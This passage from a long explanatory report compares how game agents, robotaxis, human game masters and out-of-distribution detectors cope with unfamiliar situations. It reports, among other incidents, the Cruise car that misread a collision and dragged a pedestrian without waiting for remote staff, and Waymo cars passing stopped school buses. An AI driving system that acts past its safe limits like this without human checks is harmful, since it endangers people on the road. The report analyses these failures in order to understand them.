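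The log helped most in games that depend on earlier events, and little in games where the current board shows almost everything that matters. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, the agent with the log wrote its own model of the game, extended it as new levels introduced switches, and used it to find routes of more than 50 actions. That agent scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%.

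With newer language models, this approach scores at or near 100% on the public games. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Opus 5 scored 99.9% when it built explicit models of the games, compared with 40.7% on the standard harness without code. It started each game with no recorded concepts. Over the 25 games, it recorded 742 concepts and withdrew 143 of them while revising its models. The finished models were small, with a median of ten rules per game. *Memento 3* (2026) reports 100% with the same language model and a different harness.

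*Memento 3* also lists four harnesses that left between 5 and 22 of the games unfinished. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the scores come from leaderboard entries and at least one predates Opus 5. Access to code and memory doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since a version of the OpenClaw harness with both scored 5.2% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in May.

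All the scores for agents that write such programs come from public games, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models came out after the benchmark and may have had an advantage. Astra's score of 99.9% on private games is stronger evidence that a model can work out undisclosed rules. Astra's notes described objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, which served some of the same purposes as a program.

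The games are nevertheless unusually favourable to this method. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, so a rule the agent infers correctly stays correct, and the game shows when a level is complete. A terminal agent may receive no such signal, as when the search of the log files returned zeros. The agent in a game also knows from the start that it has to explore. A terminal agent starts with a method that usually works and gets no warning when it stops working. A model can be good at noticing that its usual method has failed and still be poor at exploring an unfamiliar game. GPT-5.5 solved about three-quarters of the changed Endless Terminals tasks but scored less than 1% on the official ARC-AGI-3 games.

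## Self-driving cars outside the conditions they were built for

A driverless car that cannot continue is still in traffic, whereas a terminal agent that stops early usually leaves nothing worse than an unfinished task. The car's designers must therefore decide beforehand where it may drive and what it should do when it cannot continue.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a company intends a car to drive itself, such as types of road, speeds, weather and mapped areas. A company might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow. Waymo narrowed its domain in April 2026 by ruling out some faster roads in weather likely to cause flooding.

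The domain describes driving conditions, not the events that may happen under them. A lit city street with a 25 mph limit may be well inside the domain when a power cut turns off the traffic lights or a collision throws someone across the road. Keeping a car inside its domain therefore reduces the number of surprises but does not eliminate them.

### The parts of the system and the rule for stopping

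Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used driving software that combined learned and hand-written parts. Its investigation report, filed with California's utilities regulator, includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The car's perception software used cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect, classify and track objects. A learned model predicted where each object would go, and a planning program used those predictions to choose the car's path.

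Other rules applied after a collision or a malfunction. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car could finish its shift. In the third, it pulled over, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. Remote staff could connect to a car but did not watch it continuously.

A minimal risk condition is the stopped state that a car tries to reach when it should not keep driving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. The engineering standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

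Every way of reaching such a stop relies on assumptions. Stopping in the lane is reasonable if the traffic behind can stop too. Pulling over requires a free space, an accurate map and nobody in the way. Waiting for remote help requires a working connection and a person with time to answer. A car can therefore be in a situation that its fallback was not designed for either, and it may have no other fallback.

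### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light changed, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The table gives times from the moment the Cruise car hit her, taken from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's reconstruction.

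| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 mph |
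| 1.83 | It starts moving again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

The learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating while she was in front of it. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything else. The software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately, and almost five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. However, it did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other.

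Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman concludes from the same analysis that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, when she was about 21.5 feet away. Stopping from 18.4 mph in that distance requires a deceleration (v²/2d) of about 0.53 g if the brakes act at once, or about 0.77 g after a quarter-second delay. Most cars can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's reading is plausible for a computer-driven car. It is also compatible with Exponent's conclusion about human drivers, who often need more than a second to respond.

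The investigators disagree less about what happened next. The car's collision rules depended on what it had hit and where. After a frontal impact of this kind, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, which the rules classed as less severe, it was supposed to move out of active traffic and stop, a maneuver called an "outermost lane stop".

At the moment of impact, the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. The software also failed to recognise her as a person, but this made no difference at this stage because Cruise's rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, to allow for uncertainty about what the car had hit.

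A second error, in the car's map, also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even a stop in that lane should not have required it to move. But the map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, and the software rejected the car's position as a place to stop. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again with the pedestrian underneath it.

Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. They could hardly have prevented this, because the software didn't wait for them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

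The car could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped earlier because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the car's systems wrongly flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The rule for a failed sensor was to stop, which suited the real situation better than the rule for side impacts did.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and also accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise had already stopped its driverless service in California when it recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. It kept its public robotaxis off the road for a long time, so there was little chance to see how a corrected fallback would work in traffic.

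### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Koopman suspects that Cruise was eager to clear the lane partly because people had publicly criticized robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets. By contrast, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests to people, and some of the cars then waited too long for a reply.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. In this outage, nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster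 than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars freezing in the middle of rides and several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the 7,000 crossings show that the rule often worked but not how often it failed.

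Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose five remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day, four requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If an outage raises this to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait ten minutes for an answer.

A few workers can help many cars only if the cars need help at different times. Puzzling roadworks on one street may affect a handful of cars. A power cut affects the whole fleet at once, and since all the cars run similar software, many of them request help with the same problem. Each waiting car may also block others, which then need help too. Human drivers also get confused at dark signals, but they can decide what to do without waiting for a remote worker.

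Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the fleet an update with information about regional power outages, so that cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

More information should reduce the number of requests, but people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the checks caught mistakes, which Waymo's account does not include. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, given their poor response to a blackout. An update written for power cuts might not be enough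 for an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights.

### School buses, and a repair that did not fully hold

The San Francisco outage was unusually large, but Waymo's cars also had trouble with stopped school buses, which are common in American cities. Drivers must normally wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for the bus, then proceeded before it had turned off the lights or retracted the arm.

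Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the school district described one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo finished updating the affected cars' software on 17 November 2025 and later recalled 3,067 vehicles, a formal step that required no further repair.

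Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. However, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. This is strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the number of incidents also depends on how many buses the cars met. If the cars met five times as many buses after the update and illegally passed twice as many, the rate of illegal passing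 would have fallen by 60%.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. Police do not see every illegal pass, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count from cameras on the buses would be. The inquiry is still open and is not a finding against the company.

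Waymo's first restrictions on flooded roads did not keep its cars out of floodwater. In April, an empty car ended up in a creek in San Antonio, and crews took four days to recover it. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, and Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported in mid-May that the company was still developing a full remedy. More of its cars drove into floods that month. Limiting where and in what weather the cars drive works only if the company can predict which places will flood.

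### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, the cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The company counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
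|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The interval calculation treats crashes as independent random events and the human rate as exactly known, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow, but even much wider ones would leave a large advantage for Waymo.

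Uncertainty about the human figures matters more. They come from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. That national estimate may not be accurate for these cities. Waymo did not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which probably favours the human drivers. It also adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive, and excludes freeways from them.

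Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo was involved in much of this research, but the police and insurance data agree, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from the choice of benchmark.

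The results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The roads were urban and mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). If a company also suspends service in storms while the human figures include people who drove in them, part of the cars' advantage comes from not driving in storms. Suspending service is a legitimate way to avoid crashes, but it provides no evidence about how the cars would drive in a storm.

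### Why a good average can hide poor handling of rare events

Like a classifier's error rate, a car's overall crash rate depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose human drivers crash equally often per mile in ordinary traffic and in some rare situation that makes up one mile in 100,000. Suppose also that a self-driving car crashes one-fifth as often as they do in ordinary traffic but 100 times as often in the rare situation. The car's overall crash rate is then about 80% lower than the human one. On a day when the rare situation makes up a tenth of all miles, the same car crashes about ten times as often as people do.

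The average is still the right figure for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent over a year of similar driving. A city deciding whether to allow them on the streets during a disaster needs the crash rate in that situation, which the average barely reflects. Cruise's October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles, so the company's overall safety record contained almost no information about how a car would behave with a person underneath it. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive cited that record when he kept the fleet running after the collision.

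Crash rates also leave out failures that do not end in a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking a street during a power cut, even if the blockage delays an ambulance.

Finally, the confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, but a power cut or flood can affect hundreds of cars with the same software on the same day. Years of ordinary driving may include no such day, and even a very bad one might still leave the average better than that of human drivers. If 20 Waymo cars had serious crashes during an earthquake, the company's total would rise from 3 to 23, still 60% below the 58 expected with human drivers.

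## How people improvise, and how generated responses compare

Waymo's cars requested human confirmation of their choices at dark traffic lights because people can often respond sensibly to situations nobody planned for. Tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons make this skill easy to study. The game master describes an imaginary world, the players say what their characters attempt, and the game master decides what happens. The situation is open-ended because players may attempt anything they can describe, and a bad decision can do no worse than make the game dull.

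### How a game master answers an unplanned action

Tchernavskij, Webb and colleagues (2022), in *Readymades & Repertoires*, interviewed eight expert game masters about their recent sessions. All eight described the same basic exchange, in which a player asks a question or announces an action and the game master makes the world react. Sometimes a rule decides the result, as when a player rolls dice to see whether a character can swing from a chandelier. Otherwise, the game master works out what would probably happen in the scene as described so far. Some choose the most logical outcome, others the most dramatic or funniest, and some think of several and pick one at random.

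Acharya, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin (2021) interviewed seven game masters for *Story Improvisation in Tabletop Roleplaying Games*. One said that if players rushed off to kill the main villain before he was ready, he would work out where the villain should be at that time, which weaknesses the players could exploit, and who would take over after the villain's death.

Game masters also reuse prepared pieces. Tchernavskij and colleagues call these "readymades", a term from research on jazz and improvised theatre, where performers draw on phrases and routines they have practised. One game master keeps a stack of hand-drawn maps of different kinds of places and takes one out when the players go somewhere unexpected. Another has trouble inventing good names during play, so he copies lists into his notebook beforehand. Game masters can also move information from one encounter to another. In *Requirements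 analysis and speculative design of support tools for TTRPG game masters* (Acharya, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin, 2022), a game master explains that if players never visit a necromancer who knows something they need, they can learn it after defeating a different enemy.

When no prepared piece fits, the game master has to invent one. One of the seven in the 2021 study had planned nothing for the sewers under her city, so she described a waterfall of sewage to discourage the players from entering. When they went in anyway, she used the layout of the city and the story's subplots to work out what they might find there, and made up new places and encounters to match.

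Each invented fact restricts later ones. If the sewers lead to the castle tonight, they should still lead there next month unless something in the story has changed them. Game masters keep notes for this reason, and the game master from the sewer example also tracks what absent characters are doing. In one of her games, a rebellion would happen and fail unless the players helped it. A game master in the 2022 study warned that moving information to another character or event can also cause trouble later if that character or event matters elsewhere in the story.

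A hobbyist's essay, *World Adhesion and You*, suggests that players believe in a fact when it connects to others. An angry man in the corner of a tavern sounds made up, but a woodcutter arguing about river tariffs because the logging guild is putting pressure on local transport sounds like part of a world, even if the game master has just invented him. This is one person's opinion, but it points to a drawback of good improvisation, since the game master now has to remember the guild, the tariffs and the dispute as well as the man.

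Pettersson's *Procedural, Bespoke and Improvised Content in Roleplaying Game Sessions* divides a game's content by how it is made. Bespoke content is handmade in advance. Procedural content comes from following the game's mechanisms, such as a table of random monsters. Improvised content is made up by the participants on the spot. Most sessions mix all three. Bespoke content can give a world depth and secrets, but it takes hours of work, which procedural content saves. Improvisation can be the most fun, but it is unreliable, and a session may stall if nobody has an idea. Pettersson also argues that improvisation relies on what people already have in their heads, so truly strange material usually has to be bespoke. If so, improvisers respond well to new situations largely because they can adapt old material quickly.

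### Recognition under time pressure

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who make quick decisions with much more at stake, including fire commanders. In his recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings a typical action to mind. The commander then imagines how the action would unfold in this building and orders it if it seems to work. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the action or rejects it and considers another. The commander evaluates one option at a time instead of comparing several at once.

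Klein's evidence came largely from interviews in which experienced commanders described difficult incidents and seldom mentioned comparing options. These accounts depend on memory, and people do not always know how they reached a quick decision. The interviews with game masters have the same weakness.

The model also implies that experts should do worse in unfamiliar cases. A commander may recognise no pattern, or the wrong one, and can imagine how an action will play out only as well as he or she understands the fire. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it identified a puzzle about combining keys as Breakout. A person who notices that events do not fit the expected pattern can look for another explanation, but this takes time that an emergency may not allow.

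Game masters have an advantage over fire commanders because they can decide what is true. A game master can make an unplanned sewer lead anywhere that doesn't contradict what the players already know, but a fire in the basement is there whether or not anyone thinks of it. Skill at improvising a story is therefore weak evidence that someone would cope with an unfamiliar emergency.

### Where game masters fall short

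Skill varies widely between game masters. In the 2021 study, the less experienced game masters relied more on scripted material and struggled when players departed from it. One of them compared the job to herding cats. Most of the experienced game masters enjoyed improvising. But two of the eight experts in the study by Tchernavskij and colleagues said they felt anxious when players strayed too far from the planned story.

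Those two sometimes resorted to "railroading", or steering players onto a prepared path. *Tangent* gives an example of crude railroading from its author's youth, when a game master surrounded the players with an unbreakable invisible wall. Railroading is usually gentler, and players go along with the adventure because they know the game master has spent hours preparing it. Railroading reduces the number of unplanned situations, much as Waymo did by excluding some roads in bad weather.

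Game masters are also limited by their memory. The number of people and places to remember keeps growing, and players who return after several weeks may ask for the tavern keeper they met on their first evening. Notes help only if the game master can find the right one quickly. One of the experts checks his lists during play because his game uses Japanese-sounding names that are easy to confuse.

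The work is also tiring. The experts' preparation time ranged from an hour or two to four or five times the length of the session, or up to 20 hours for a four-hour session. *Tangent* lists never getting tired or lazy as an advantage of gamebooks and computer games. Neither the essay nor the interviews measure how often game masters forget things or run out of energy, so a comparison with machines should not assume that they never do.

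### Restricted choices or an inconsistent world

*Tangent* (2020) judges automated game masters by openness, meaning how far the world responds to whatever players do, and by self-consistency. It concludes that a program can offer one or the other, and that only a human game master offers both.

Its main example of restricted choice is the gamebook, a printed adventure in numbered paragraphs. In *The Warlock of Firetop Mountain*, the reader breaks down a door and a wild-haired old man rushes out, waving a chair leg. The reader may shout at him or attack him. With a human game master, a player could also offer him clean clothes, tie him up or shut the door again. In the book, the old man gives the same information to every reader who talks to him, and the encounter has no later consequences. A game master could turn him into an ally, or have his family hunt down whoever killed him.

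Simple arithmetic explains why gamebooks are so restrictive. If a book offered two options at every step and its paths never rejoined, eight choices in a row would require

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 paragraphs,

whereas these books typically had 300 to 400. Authors therefore let the paths rejoin, after which the text cannot reflect which path the reader took unless the reader keeps a record. The Fabled Lands series did this with keywords. A reader who helped a pretender to the throne wrote down a word, and later paragraphs depended on it. Even these books rarely offered more than half a dozen choices at once.

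Adventure, the text game in which players could not climb the trees, accepted two-word commands made up of a verb and a noun. *Tangent* calls it a flowchart in disguise because it hid the player's options without adding any. At the other extreme, AI Dungeon would continue any sentence but soon failed to keep the buildings in its story consistent.

The argument describes these programs well but is weaker as a claim about all programs. *Tangent* accepts that a program could offer any number of options given enough time and money, and it says that few human game masters can offer complete freedom in a convincing world. Most fall back on railroading. Openness and consistency therefore conflict for any human or machine with limited time and memory, and the conflict should ease for programs that have more of both.

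### Keeping the story consistent

There is some evidence that it has eased. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) examines the podcast "Adventure AI", in which a human game master ran Dungeons & Dragons with ideas from a language model called Alex. Players in the first season were concerned about inconsistencies. Those concerns had disappeared by the fifth and twelfth seasons, when the show used a model with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The study credits the better model. But the first-season players suggested that the inconsistencies might have arisen because the game master had not told Alex about their characters or what they had done. Without that information, Alex could not have stayed consistent with earlier events.

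*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) compared two versions of a game in which the player interrogates a suspect. One version used a language model alone, and the other added a structured tree of knowledge about the case. The 33 participants gave both versions similar, fairly high ratings for the consistency of the suspect's personality and for conversational memory. Ratings differed more on questions about progress in the game and how it delivered information.

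These ratings suggest that a current model can keep one character consistent through an interrogation without much help. The model may still have contradicted itself in ways the players missed. About 91% of the participants used generative AI every day, so they may have been better than most people at getting sensible answers from it. A single interrogation also requires far less memory than a campaign that lasts for months.

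In a single session, then, language models probably keep facts straight about as well as an ordinary game master. Over a long campaign, a program with a searchable log should do better than a person with a notebook, at least on facts that somebody recorded. Neither study compared them over a campaign, so this is an inference from how the two store information.

### Inventing a response, and inventing the same one again

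Language models can certainly invent usable material. Alex came up with the plot twists that ended the podcast's first and fifth seasons.

Earlier experiments put dialogue programs on stage with human improvisers. *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* (2017) describes shows in which audiences tried to tell human-led from AI-led improvisation. In one test, the performers deceived the audience into believing an AI was performing, then asked them to compare that performance with a real AI's. This is a useful control, because people may judge the same lines differently if they think a machine produced them. *Improbotics* (2018) compared 2,248 lines from a dialogue program with 410 spoken by human improvisers, 334 typed by a human and 1,675 from scripts. The human lines were shorter than the program's when typed and longer when spoken, and they contained more grammar and spelling mistakes. These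 measures of style are little help in judging whether a line suited the scene.

*Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025), a more recent comparison, also found a difference in style between transcripts of human role-playing sessions and sessions generated by a language model. The human game master spoke rather like a book, while the players spoke casually. On a measure of subordinate clauses, the game master scored 1.65 and the players 0.63. In the generated sessions, the scores were 3.72 and 3.01, so the two roles sounded much more alike, despite having different instructions.

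Models also tend to resemble each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open questions with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. To compare two answers, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is

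s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family even produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

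When the models wrote a metaphor about time, a plot of their answers showed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues call the overall pattern an "artificial hivemind" and warn that it could make human thinking more uniform.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated questions are a poor standard of comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A fairer standard is pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief. They identified such pairs by having a language model label the ideas and, separately, by grouping the embeddings. The figures from Jiang and colleagues in the table come from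 a sampling method intended to increase variety.

| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But that doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

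Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons were rarer. Much of the variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, a river appeared in 85.1%, so two picked at random would both contain a river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so these figures overstate how repetitive the answers were in general.

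Rewording the request helped somewhat. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. One of these wordings described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Neither study shows whether people would have been more original. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online in a small pilot, but decided not to use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

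Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's answers were, even after adjusting for differences in how the answers were structured. This is the best evidence here that the similarity isn't only due to the question. However, the study only covers models available by January 2025, and taking a creativity test is very different from running a game.

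A player who asks for one innkeeper would not notice this sameness. It becomes a problem when the player has met thirty innkeepers, or when a thousand groups using copies of the same game master all meet the same one. Human game masters repeat themselves too, and seven of the eight experts used lists, tables or programs to supply ideas. One of them wrote a script that picks random words from a dictionary database. From words including "featherweight", "burglar", "cosmologist" and "amnesic", he made up a very thin burglar who had taken a blow to the head and might be obsessed with astronomy. A programmer could give a language model random words in the same way. This should make its answers more varied, since the variety would no longer have to come from the model.

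Language models can probably produce single ideas as good as a typical game master's, and they are faster. The evidence suggests that a group of people does better across many answers to the same request.

### Judging whether a response fits

A response can be original and consistent with every known fact and still spoil the game, for example by killing a character whose player has done nothing wrong. The game master has to judge whether an action is possible and whether its result suits the story and the players.

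Programs have improved at the first of these judgements. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a system in which one language model runs the game and another, the judge, can reject players' actions, a check that AI Dungeon did not have. Nine expert volunteers played it, and their feedback on the judge was positive overall, particularly on whether its rejections were legitimate.

However, most of the nine said their choices only slightly affected the game. A program that accepts any reasonable action but continues much the same story is not open in *Tangent*'s sense, because the player's actions barely change the world. To the player, this is similar to railroading, even if nobody planned the story in advance. The system used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2, which were small or old by 2026, so stronger models might adapt the story more.

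*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) had 12 users compare two versions of a language-model game master in longer sessions. Eight users in an earlier pilot had been satisfied with the first version and willing to play again. Like the feedback on *CriticaLLM*, these reactions are only to programs, so they do not show whether the same players would have preferred a human game master.

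In the podcast, the model, Alex, supplied ideas but did not explain what was at stake, leave clues or keep to a theme. The human game master did those things, chose the ideas that suited the game's tone, and handled questions of fairness when a plot twist affected a player's character. *Co-Creativity at the Table* found that game masters' need for this kind of support stayed much the same while the model improved. But the show's format gave these tasks to a person, so the podcast provides little evidence about how Alex would have handled them alone.

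Judging what fits also requires information that a text-based program may not receive. One of the experts keeps a mental list of each character's skills and uses it to give every player a turn in the spotlight. At a table, a game master can see who has stopped paying attention, but a program that receives only typed commands has to infer this from silence, which could also mean that the player is thinking.

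## Recognising an unfamiliar situation while the system is running

Game masters usually notice when players leave the prepared story, because their notes don't cover what the players have just said. A program needs an explicit test to recognise an unfamiliar situation, and it can apply that test to its inputs, its outputs or the results of its actions.

### Checks written as rules

Programmers can build several kinds of check into a rule-based system. A precondition check tests whether an action's requirements are met before the system takes it. For example, the delivery robot might take a ramp only if its camera shows nothing solid on the ramp. A range limit rejects values the programmer considers impossible, such as a wheel speed of 300 mph. A contradiction check looks for facts that cannot both be true, such as that the loan applicant is 18 and has held the same job for twenty years.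 A program without a catch-all rule can also report that no rule applies, much as MYCIN displayed sample answers when it did not recognise what a physician had typed.

None of these checks would stop the imaginary robot at the flood. The camera shows no solid object on the ramp, every reading is within its normal range, the map matches the robot's position, and the rule for going forward applies. The programmer could add a water sensor and a depth limit, but these would help only with water.

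Occasionally a check catches an event that nobody anticipated, as when a sensor check stopped the Cruise car that was dragging a pedestrian. A general check, such as whether two measurements agree, can catch more unforeseen events than a check for one hazard, but its alarm is less useful for deciding what to do.

Engineers can also state such conditions in formal logic and have a separate program, called a run-time monitor, test them continuously. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that use only past measurements from predictive ones, which also forecast what the system will do next. If a robot must stay at least half a metre from people, a monitor without forecasts raises the alarm once the robot is too close, whereas a predictive monitor may raise it while there is still time to brake. Some errors are hard to express in logic, so engineers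 may instead use indirect signs of them, such as inputs unlike the training data.

### Three scores for a learned classifier

An image classifier computes one output number for each of its categories, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j).

The simplest familiarity score is the highest of these probabilities. If it is low, no class is clearly the most likely, and the input may be unfamiliar.

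However, softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Suppose the robot's classifier has the categories road, pavement and grass, and outputs (5, 1, 0) for a dry street and (1, −3, −4) for a flooded one. Each output is 4 lower for the flooded street, so the differences are the same, and softmax gives "road" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), or 0.976, for both streets.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the outputs:

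E = −ln Σ exp(f_j).

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input.

| Outputs | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 0.976 | −1.02 |

The two scores are related by ln p_max = E + f_max, where f_max is the highest output. Softmax therefore adds back the highest output, which is what distinguished the two streets. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that this number matters because training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. In their example, a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a top probability of 1.0 to a new photograph of that kind and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11 respectively.

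Distance scores compare the input with the training examples directly. They usually use the network's internal features, a list of numbers z that it computes from the picture, because two pictures of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. One is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example. The other is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre μ of a group of examples,

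M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where Σ here stands for the matrix that describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a picture with a brightness of 140 has a distance of 4.

Both versions depend on what the features represent. If the network has learned features that leave out the colour and texture of the ground, a flooded street may have almost the same features as a dry one, so its distance from the training examples will be small.

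### Measuring a detector

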